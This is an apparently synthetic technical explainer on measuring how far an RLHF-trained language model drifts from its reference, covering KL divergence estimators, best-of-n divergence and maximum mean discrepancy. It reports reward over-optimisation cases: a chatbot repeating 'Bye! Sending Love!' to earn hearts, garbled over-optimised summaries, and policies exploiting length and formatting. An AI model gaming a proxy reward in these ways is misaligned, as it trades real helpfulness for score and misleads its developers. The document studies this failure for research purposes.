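# Measuring how far an optimised language model has moved from its reference: KL divergence, maximum mean discrepancy and the loss of true reward

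## What does it mean for a policy to move away from its reference?

Drift is the difference between the responses a language model gives after training on a reward and the responses of the model it started from. Researchers measure it mainly with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares probabilities, and occasionally with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average features. They track drift because, past some point, further training may keep raising the reward score while the real quality of the responses falls.

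A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one. The probability of a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of those token probabilities,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ stands for the ones before it. So for each prompt the model amounts to a probability distribution over all possible responses, and someone who asks the same question twice gets two draws from it. Reinforcement learning has the word "policy" for whatever chooses actions. Here the prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and the language model in training is the policy. The reference policy is the fixed model from which one measures. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement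 Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual choice: the instruction-tuned model, which has learned to answer questions by imitation and has not yet met a reward. Sometimes an earlier checkpoint of the reward training takes its place.

### From human preferences to a proxy reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with an instruction-tuned model, which writes pairs of responses to the same prompts. People mark the response they prefer in each pair, and developers fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model is a network, usually a converted language model, that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score $r$. The standard fit assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))})$, so a response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred.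 Only differences in score affect this probability, so the score has no natural zero. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for KL divergence from the reference.

This last step raises a score called the proxy reward, which stands in for the gold reward, the true quality of a response. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines the gold reward as an unobserved function that encodes human preferences.

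*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial chatbot for which a proxy reward and helpfulness diverged. The team at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a chatbot's message. Users did so for about 0.1% of messages, often to close a conversation on a warm note. The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on this score together with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, so optimising the proxy did change what users did. The same version lost the most on the helpfulness score. When optimised too hard for the heart score, the policy began repeating farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The likely reason is that people give hearts at the end of a chat, so a farewell predicts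 a heart, whether or not the user has finished.

Researchers call this over-optimisation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) write in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that optimising against a fixed reward model almost always improves that model's score, but improves the true reward only for an initial period, after which performance often regresses. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains the difference by saying that an over-optimised policy does get better at the proxy, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of the true goal.

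A policy that moves far enough from its reference can produce grotesque text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes summaries from a policy that its developers had optimised too far against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. The policy's summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics opens "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and closes with an obscene plea to change "this policy". Much the same plea appears in its summaries of posts about a landlady and a work computer. Readers can see this failure without measuring a divergence, so measurement is more useful earlier, when the responses still read well.

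### Why distance might tell us something

A reward model is trained on responses that the starting model wrote. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why its fit can worsen as the policy changes. A network that cannot represent human preferences exactly has to approximate them, and training fits them most closely on the responses that are most common in the data. As the policy changes, the reward model has to score other kinds of responses, for which a different approximation would be better. More labels on the starting model's responses would not fix this, because even with unlimited data the reward model converges to the best approximation for those responses, which is generally not the best one for the current policy's.

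The same authors show the effect in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions in place of text. The reward model at first agrees with the true reward about which of two sampled actions is better. This agreement falls quickly as the policy moves, and the true reward rises and then drops. For language models, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) similarly reports that over-optimisation came with a marked rise in the number of tokens per response that had no support in the reward model's training data.

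But some faults of the proxy appear much closer to the reference. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reward models correlate very strongly with response length, and traced this to the models' training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies also exploit markdown formatting, stock phrases and emojis. Training can favour a cue like length from the first step, among responses of a kind the reward model has seen many times.

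The argument from training data gives a reason to expect a link between the policy's distance from its reference and the gold reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give two reasons to expect that link to be loose. A policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which raises KL divergence but leaves the proxy and gold rewards unchanged. A very small, well-aimed change can also alter the policy's behaviour substantially.

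The size of the KL divergence does not determine how much a policy's quality has changed. Suppose a policy ends every response with a harmless closing phrase that the reference used once in a thousand responses. The KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms), but the quality has hardly changed. Now suppose the reference answers a certain yes-or-no question wrongly 40% of the time and the policy answers it wrongly every time. The divergence is smaller, at $\ln(1/0.4) \approx 0.9$ nats, but the loss of quality is much larger.

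### A gold reward that experimenters can see

Testing whether true quality varies with distance requires measuring it at many points in many training runs, and human labels are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, which means drawing n responses from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. Because the gold model can score any response cheaply, they could plot both the gold and proxy rewards against the KL divergence from the starting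 policy.

Later studies keep the same design but change the models and data. Coste and colleagues used openly available models and flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs, because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, with up to 300,000 comparisons.

The large gap in size between the gold model and its proxies is meant to imitate the gap between human preferences and any network that tries to capture them. It is hard to say how good the imitation is, because the gold model is itself a network fitted to preference data and may well share blind spots with its proxies that people don't have. Ackermann and colleagues checked part of their work using GPT-4.1 nano as a different judge, and their method kept its advantage, but this check also relied on a language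 model rather than people. These experiments can show that gold reward falls while proxy reward rises, and under what conditions, but they are weaker evidence of how soon people would start to rate the outputs as worse.

### Four things one can compare

"How far has the policy moved?" has no single answer until one says what to compare.

The most detailed comparison uses token probabilities. One runs both models over the same response and compares the probabilities they assign at every position. This requires internal access to both models, which developers have during training. Shifts too small to notice at one position compound over a response. If the policy gives each of 100 tokens a probability 5% higher than the reference does, it is about 130 times as likely as the reference to produce the whole response.

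When the models' probabilities are unavailable, we can only compare samples of their responses. Looking for exact matches is of little use because almost any long response is unique, so even two samples from the same model would have almost no responses in common. The comparison therefore needs some measure of similarity between texts.

An embedding provides a notion of similarity between responses. It is a list of numbers that a network computes from a text, with similar texts getting similar lists, so two phrasings of one answer end up close together. Token probabilities alone don't show that two responses are paraphrases. But the comparison misses whatever the embedding leaves out. If the embedding captures topic and tone but barely registers a "not", a policy that reverses its advice will seem not to have moved. The network that computes the embedding also has to stay fixed. Huang and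 colleagues feed the policy's own internal activations into the reward model because those activations change as the policy changes. That would be a defect in a measurement of drift, because the measure would change along with the policy.

Reward scores reduce each response to one number, and two comparisons of these scores are easy to confuse. If a single reward model scores responses from both the policy and the reference, a difference between the two sets of scores reflects drift, but only the part that affects that model's scores. If two reward models score the same responses, a difference reflects how the reward models differ, and it can be large even when the policy has not moved. Because scores have no natural zero and their scale can vary, two reward models that rank every response identically could look far apart. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted every reward model so that the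 starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the scores, before comparing them.

Comparing models by their scores instead of their token probabilities loses information. Two models with identical token probabilities produce identical distributions of texts, embeddings and scores, but models with identical scores can produce very different texts. For example, if a reward model's scores don't depend on language, they wouldn't change if the policy switched from English to French.

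### Prompt by prompt, or all together

A policy has a separate distribution over responses for every prompt, so the distance between two policies also depends on how one treats the prompts. Aouad and colleagues give the standard form, which computes the KL divergence between the two models' response distributions for each prompt and then averages over prompts. The alternative is to pool each model's responses across all prompts and compare the two pools.

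Pooling responses across prompts can hide drift completely. Suppose two questions are equally common, and the reference answers "yes" to the first 90% of the time and "no" to the second 90% of the time, while the policy does the reverse. Each model's pooled responses are half "yes" and half "no", so any distance between the two pools is zero, even though the KL divergence on each question is about 1.76 nats. When both models receive the same mix of prompts, the pooled KL divergence can never exceed the average of the per-prompt divergences. Comparing prompt-response pairs instead of responses alone restores the information that pooling loses.

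People still pool responses across prompts because a per-prompt comparison that works from texts alone needs many responses to each prompt, and most collections have one or a few. Aouad and colleagues drew 600 responses from the reference for each of 1,000 prompts, and few evaluations of a large model could generate that many. The per-prompt average also doesn't show how the shift is spread across prompts. An average of 1 nat may mean a small shift on every prompt, or a shift of 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the others.

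### Why KL divergence is not strictly a distance

A divergence is a number computed from two distributions that is never negative and is zero only when they are the same. A mathematical distance must also be symmetric, so that A is as far from B as B is from A, and obey the triangle inequality, so that going from A to B through C is never shorter than going directly. KL divergence satisfies neither condition, but practitioners still call it "KL distance", which Lambert attributes to convenience.

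If the reference opens 1% of its responses with an apology and the policy opens 50% with one, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference, measured on this feature alone, is 1.61 nats. This figure averages over the policy's responses. The divergence in the other direction, which averages over the reference's responses, is 0.64 nats. The first figure is larger because the policy often does something that the reference almost never does. The usual RLHF penalty uses the first direction.

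A checkpoint from halfway through training might apologise in 10% of its responses. The policy's divergence from this checkpoint is 0.51 nats, and the checkpoint's divergence from the reference is 0.14. These add up to 0.65, well under half of the 1.61 nats measured directly between the policy and the reference. A series of steps that each look harmless when measured separately can therefore take a policy a long way from where it began. This matters when developers replace the reference during training. Ackermann and colleagues do this each time they retrain the reward model, measuring from the latest policy because the new reward model should be accurate near it. They acknowledge that this weakens the constraint. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each stage but puts no fixed limit on its distance from the original model.

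## How is KL divergence from the reference defined and estimated?

For a single prompt $x$, the KL divergence of the policy $\pi$ from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to a response, where the average runs over responses that the policy writes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

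A response that is eight times as likely under the policy as under the reference contributes $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ nats each time the policy writes it. A response that is less likely under the policy contributes a negative amount, but the expected value under the policy is never negative.

The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Hold fixed everything before position $t$ and average over the token at $t$: the result is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. Averaging again over whatever the policy may have written up to there gives the decomposition that Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use for language models:

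$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $T$ is the length of the response and itself varies from draw to draw.

In a toy example, each response has two tokens. The first is "Yes" or "No", and the second is a full stop or an exclamation mark. The reference opens with each word half the time and follows either with an exclamation mark 10% of the time. After training, the policy opens with "Yes" 80% of the time. It follows "Yes" with an exclamation mark 50% of the time, but still follows "No" with one 10% of the time.

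The first token contributes $0.8\ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.5) \approx 0.19$ nats. After "Yes", the two distributions over punctuation differ by $0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) \approx 0.51$ nats, and after "No" they are identical. The policy outputs "Yes" 80% of the time, so the second token contributes $0.8 \times 0.51 \approx 0.41$ nats, and the total is 0.60. The table below shows the same total calculated from the four complete responses. Its last three columns are estimators that the section on sampling explains.

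| Response | Policy | Reference | k1 (log-ratio) | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes! | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 | 2.16 | 1.20 |
| Yes. | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| No! | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.92 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| No. | 0.18 | 0.45 | −0.92 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Average over the policy's responses | | | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

### The penalty and its optimum

RLHF uses this divergence as a cost. The standard objective is to maximise

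$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward and developers choose the weight $\beta$. The distribution that maximises it is the reference, reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

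So if one response scores a point higher than another, its relative probability rises by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose the reward model in the toy example gives "Yes!" one point and everything else zero. The optimum then raises the probability of "Yes!" from 5% to 28% at $\beta = 0.5$, and to 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) includes a formula for the KL divergence of such an optimum from the reference. In the notation used here, it is the optimum's mean reward divided by $\beta$, minus $\log Z$. This comes to 0.28 nats at $\beta = 0.5$ and 2.99 nats at $\beta = 0.1$.

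Adding a constant to every score leaves the optimum unchanged, as it should when scores have no natural zero. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. A response that the reference never gives has probability zero at the optimum, however high its score. Real training only approaches this optimum, and whether the penalty also prevents a loss of gold reward has to be tested empirically.

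### Estimating the divergence from samples

No one can sum over every possible response, so developers draw responses from the policy and average some quantity over them. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that many RLHF libraries still follow, compared three such quantities. With $w = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, they are

$$k_1 = -\log w, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log w)^2, \qquad k_3 = w - 1 - \log w.$$

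The first, k1, is the plain log-ratio from the definition. It is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but noisy. In the toy example it is 2.08 on 40% of draws and negative on the rest.

The squared form k2 is never negative. Its average agrees with KL to second order when the two distributions are close. The toy distributions are not close, so k2 averages 0.95 nats, while their KL is 0.60 nats.

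The third form, k3, adds $w - 1$ to k1. The average of $w$ over the policy's own responses is 1, because multiplying each $\pi(y)$ by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ and summing adds up the reference's probabilities. The added term therefore does not change the mean. It tends to be positive where k1 is negative, so it cancels much of the noise. The result is never negative, because $\log w \le w - 1$. In the toy example, the standard deviation of a single draw falls from 1.24 nats with k1 to 0.54 with k3.

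Schulman tested all three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. When the true divergence was 0.5 nats, k2 overestimated it by 25% on average, while k3 was unbiased and slightly less noisy than k1. He concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2.

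On language models, k3 can do much worse than these tests suggest. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) trained the small model GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and measured its divergence from its starting point on 512 prompts, with 4,000 responses to each. Using one response per prompt, k1 gave an estimate of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The k3 estimate varies so much because the policy occasionally writes a negative review that was common under the reference but is now very improbable, which makes $w$ enormous. Amini et al. attribute k3's low average to numerical instability. A finite sample that misses a few rare, huge values would also have a low average.

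The same paper offers a better estimator. A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary each time it writes one, so the estimator can calculate the exact KL divergence between the policy's and the reference's next-token distributions at each position of a sampled response, rather than relying on the single token the policy drew. It then adds these values up. The only remaining randomness is in which contexts the policy reaches. In the film-review test, this cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, and the estimate can't be negative.

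Amini and colleagues also claimed a proof that the exact-per-token estimate never has a higher variance than k1. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, dispute this and give a counterexample. To construct a simple one, suppose the reference has four equally likely two-token responses, A1, A2, B1 and B2, and the policy never writes B2 but writes the other three equally often. Every response that the policy writes then has the same log-ratio, $\ln(4/3) \approx 0.29$, so k1 is exact after one draw. The per-token estimate is 0.06 for a response that starts with A and 0.75 for one that starts with B, so it has the right average but a higher variance than k1. This happens because the noise in one token can cancel the noise in the next, and averaging each position separately removes that cancellation. The problem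 seems to matter little in practice, since Re and colleagues found that the per-token estimate had lower variance than k1 in every configuration of models and losses that they tested.

Storing a probability for every token in a vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so some developers keep only the $K$ most likely tokens and lump the rest together. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that this never overestimates the divergence. The shortfall equals the probability of the lumped tail times the KL divergence within it, and the paper puts the tail's probability at no more than 1% when $K$ is 100. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, remove the bias by also sampling one token from the tail and weighting it appropriately.

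The k1 estimate is often negative, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that clipping it at zero makes it biased. In the toy example, clipping single draws of k1 raises their average from 0.60 to 0.83. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* notes that k3 is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the policy itself. On text from an older checkpoint or a fixed dataset, k3 is still non-negative, but its average generally differs from the KL divergence.

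Rounding becomes a problem when the policy and the reference are nearly equal, as they usually are at the start of training. The terms of the KL sum then have mixed signs and are much larger than their total, so small rounding errors in the terms can exceed the total. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, shows this in 32-bit arithmetic for both directions of KL and all three sampled forms, and expects it to be worse in the lower-precision formats common in large-scale training. He didn't measure the effect on a training run, and he notes that the reward's gradient may dominate at the start of training.

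### Why a good estimate can give a wrong penalty

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, which gives the direction to change the policy's parameters to reduce the divergence. Changing the parameters changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy writes that response. Software that differentiates a sampled estimate accounts for only the change in the log-ratio, because it treats the sampled responses as fixed.

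Tang and Munos derive the gradient that each estimator gives when differentiated. The gradient of k1 averages exactly zero, because probabilities sum to one and their changes cancel, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. For a single token, differentiating k3 gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the divergence in the opposite direction. Only k2, the biased estimator, gives the right gradient. Penalising the opposite divergence, as k3 does, changes the optimal policy from the exponential reweighting to $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, with $\lambda$ set so that the probabilities sum to one.

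Software can also subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number, so that the reinforcement-learning algorithm makes responses with high estimates rarer. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared placing k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss, the function that the software differentiates, while training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Of the four combinations, only k1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient, and it trained stably. With k1 in the loss, some runs became unstable. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed. For a single token, the gradient of this penalty is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ minus the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. The first term pulls the policy towards the reference and the second pushes it away, which may explain the collapse. GRPO,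 a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, uses k3 in the loss, which gave a biased gradient but trained stably.

These papers disagree about whether the penalty should target the divergence between whole responses or sum a separate loss at each token. The token-by-token loss ignores how an early token affects later ones. In the toy example, choosing "Yes" leads to a context in which the policy's punctuation diverges from the reference's by 0.51 nats, but the token-by-token loss doesn't count that divergence when updating the probability of "Yes". Tang and Munos therefore call its gradient partial at best. Shah and colleagues also target the divergence between whole responses, and report that configurations with unbiased gradients produced better models. Zhang and Ba still recommend the token-by-token loss, because a reasoning trace may have thousands of tokens and the response-level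 penalty penalises each one for all the divergence that follows it. The experiments don't show which target is better, since they compare different estimators on different tasks.

A published KL curve may not show the quantity that the penalty restrains during training. A run can report an accurate k3 estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ throughout while its gradient restrains a different quantity.

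### Per-token and per-response figures

The per-response divergence is a sum over tokens, so it grows with length even when the divergence per token stays the same. If the policy and reference differ by an average of 0.02 nats per token, the divergence is 2 nats for a 100-token response and 8 nats for a 400-token response.

Reward models tend to favour long responses, so this inflation is likely to occur during RLHF. The extra length itself adds little to the KL divergence. For example, a reference that ends its response with probability 1% at each token writes about 100 tokens on average. A policy that ends with probability 0.5% writes about 200. If the two agree on everything else, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.31 nats. But any other difference between them accumulates over twice as many tokens.

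Dividing by length removes the inflation but creates other problems. A policy can pad its responses with text that the reference would also have predicted, which lowers the per-token average without undoing any earlier change. The average can also be calculated in two ways. Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often, one of 10 tokens and one of 100, and each totals 5 nats. Dividing each total by its own length and then averaging gives 0.28 nats per token, while dividing all the nats by all the tokens gives 0.09. Two papers that report "KL per token" may therefore be reporting different quantities, and neither figure can be compared with a per-response one unless the lengths are known.

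### The divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling changes the distribution of responses without training anything, and its divergence from the reference has a simple formula:

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

That is 0.64 nats for $n = 4$, 1.84 for $n = 16$ and 3.17 for $n = 64$. The formula doesn't depend on response length or the size of the rewards.

We can derive it by ranking all possible responses by proxy reward and letting $u$ be the fraction of the reference's probability that lies below a given response. If no two responses tie and none has a sizeable probability, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw. For the best of $n$ draws, its density is $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ under that density. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

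Real language models give some responses a sizeable probability, which makes the formula an upper bound rather than an exact value. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves the bound for every $n$ and every prompt. If ties are broken at random, each draw has a distinct rank, and the formula is exact for the ranks. But several ranks can correspond to the same response, and merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers that the reference gives equally often. Best-of-4 picks the higher-scoring one 15 times in 16, so the divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. At $n = 64$ the divergence is close to its maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula gives 3.17. The formula is close to the true value for long, varied responses but can be far too high for short factual ones.

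### The opposite direction and forgetting

The usual direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, penalises responses that are unlikely under the reference but is fairly insensitive to responses the policy has stopped giving. Suppose the reference gives each of two equally good proofs of a theorem half the time, and the policy always gives the first. The usual divergence is $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. The divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, is infinite because the policy never gives the second proof.

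Most of this literature calls $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ the reverse KL, as Amos does, but Tang and Munos use "reverse" for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. It is therefore safer to check the order of the arguments than to rely on the name.

A divergence that grows when a model abandons its old behaviour could be used to measure forgetting, the loss of abilities that the model had before it learned a new task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. Both taught the new task about equally well, but reinforcement learning preserved more of the earlier abilities. The paper reports that the amount of forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task's prompts. If so, developers could estimate damage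 to old skills without testing them. The paper's explanation is that many policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to where it began.

*RL's Razor* claims a stronger link between KL divergence and forgetting than a later test found. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) estimated $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ from 100 examples and compared it with the drop in performance on other tasks. The correlation across all its models, methods and datasets was 0.52, so the divergence accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in that drop. When two kinds of supervised fine-tuning were compared, the one with the larger divergence did not always cause more forgetting. Noise from so small a sample would weaken any correlation, but the result is evidence against using a KL value to measure how much ability a model has lost.

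### Which reference?

So far the reference has been an earlier version of the same model. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, use human language as the reference instead. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the final answer and gives no credit for the reasoning text before it. Some models trained this way write reasoning that people struggle to follow. The paper defines language drift as $\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{human}} \,\|\, \pi)$ averaged over prompts, where $P_{\text{human}}$ is the unknown distribution of what people would write.

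Its main theorems are that this quantity has no upper limit under RLVR, that it does have one under supervised fine-tuning, and that capping it also caps the reward a model can reach. The proofs depend heavily on the direction of the divergence. Because the average is taken over what people write, the divergence is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything a person might write. A model that answered every question with the same plain English solution would have infinite language drift by this definition, even though its output would be perfectly legible. The third theorem relies on a similar effect, because a policy that puts all its probability on the correct answer gives none to the wrong answers that people sometimes give. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a change in the answers alone can produce the divergence. The theorem therefore doesn't show that readable reasoning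 has to be sacrificed for reward.

The experiments measure legibility rather than KL divergence, because no one has access to $P_{\text{human}}$. Three small instruction-tuned models were given part of a reasoning trace, without the question, and had to predict which answer it leads to. The traces came from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained on school mathematics. For the Llama and Gemma models, traces from RLVR were harder to follow than traces from supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen there was almost no difference, and about two-thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop after answering. The pattern fits the paper's hypothesis that language drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour, but three small models are weak evidence for it.

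The reference can also move. Ackermann and colleagues replace theirs at each stage of training, and Zhang and Ba let it change continuously. Their reference is a running average of the policy's own parameters,

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta,$$

with $\eta$ a little below 1. Two earlier methods, TR-DPO and WARP, used similar averages with a response-level divergence, whereas this one applies the penalty token by token. Together with the sampled-tail estimator described above, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a set of olympiad mathematics problems from 50.8% to 53.9%.

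When the reference is a moving average of the policy's parameters, the KL divergence from it does not measure total drift. If every update shifted the parameters by the same amount and the penalty had no effect, an average with $\eta = 0.99$ would trail the policy by about 100 updates. The measured divergence depends on that gap, so it would settle at a roughly constant level while the policy kept moving at a steady speed. Developers who want to know the total drift therefore have to measure the divergence from the original model as well.

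## How does maximum mean discrepancy compare two sets of responses?

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs only a sample of responses from each model and a way to score how similar any two responses are, whereas KL divergence requires the models' probabilities. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) uses MMD to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. The calculation works for anything that can be compared in pairs. Researchers have applied it to the scores of two reward models, which does not measure how far a language model has moved from its reference, and have also used it as a penalty during training.

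### From a kernel to a distance

The similarity rule is a kernel, a function $k(y, y')$ that takes two responses and returns a number, usually higher the more alike they are. A similarity score is a kernel only if some feature map $\phi$ turns each response into a list of numbers so that $k(y,y') = \phi(y)\cdot\phi(y')$, the sum of the products of matching entries. The list can be infinitely long, because maximum mean discrepancy can be calculated from the kernel values without writing the list out.

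In the toy example from the discussion of KL divergence, each response is "Yes" or "No" followed by an exclamation mark or a full stop. A simple kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. "Yes!" and "Yes." score 1, "Yes!" and "No." score 0, and any response scores 2 with itself. This kernel's feature map has four entries, which record whether the first token is "Yes", whether it is "No", whether the second is an exclamation mark and whether it is a full stop. "Yes!" becomes (1, 0, 1, 0).

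Averaged over the policy's responses, the features are (0.80, 0.20, 0.42, 0.58). For the reference they are (0.50, 0.50, 0.10, 0.90). MMD is the straight-line distance between these two averages:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \big\| \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\phi(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\phi(z)] \big\| = \sqrt{0.30^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.32^2 + 0.32^2} \approx 0.62.$$

Squaring the distance and multiplying out removes the features and leaves only kernel values:

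$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are independent responses from the policy, and $z$ and $z'$ are independent responses from the reference. In the toy example this is $1.193 + 1.320 - 2 \times 1.064 = 0.385$, the square of 0.62. The result is large when responses resemble others from the same model more than they resemble the other model's.

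Some papers write "MMD" for the squared MMD. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this, so a value of 0.03 in its notation is an MMD of about 0.17 in the notation used here. Its appendix also mistakenly states that the squared quantity obeys the triangle inequality. If a checkpoint's average features lie halfway between the reference's and the policy's, at a distance of 1 from each, the two squared distances add up to 2, but the squared distance from the reference to the policy is 4. The unsquared MMD obeys the inequality and is symmetric, unlike KL divergence, which has neither property and so is not a true distance.

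### The witness function

MMD is also the largest gap that any function $f$ of bounded size can show between the two models' average values:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \max_{\|f\| \le 1} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(z)] \Big).$$

The allowed functions are weighted sums of the features, $f(y) = w\cdot\phi(y)$, and the norm $\|f\|$ is the length of the weight vector $w$. Without the bound on the norm, doubling $f$ would double the gap. For a given $w$, the gap is the dot product of $w$ and the difference between the two average feature lists. Among vectors of length 1, the one pointing in the same direction as the difference gives the largest product. That product equals the length of the difference, so the two definitions agree.

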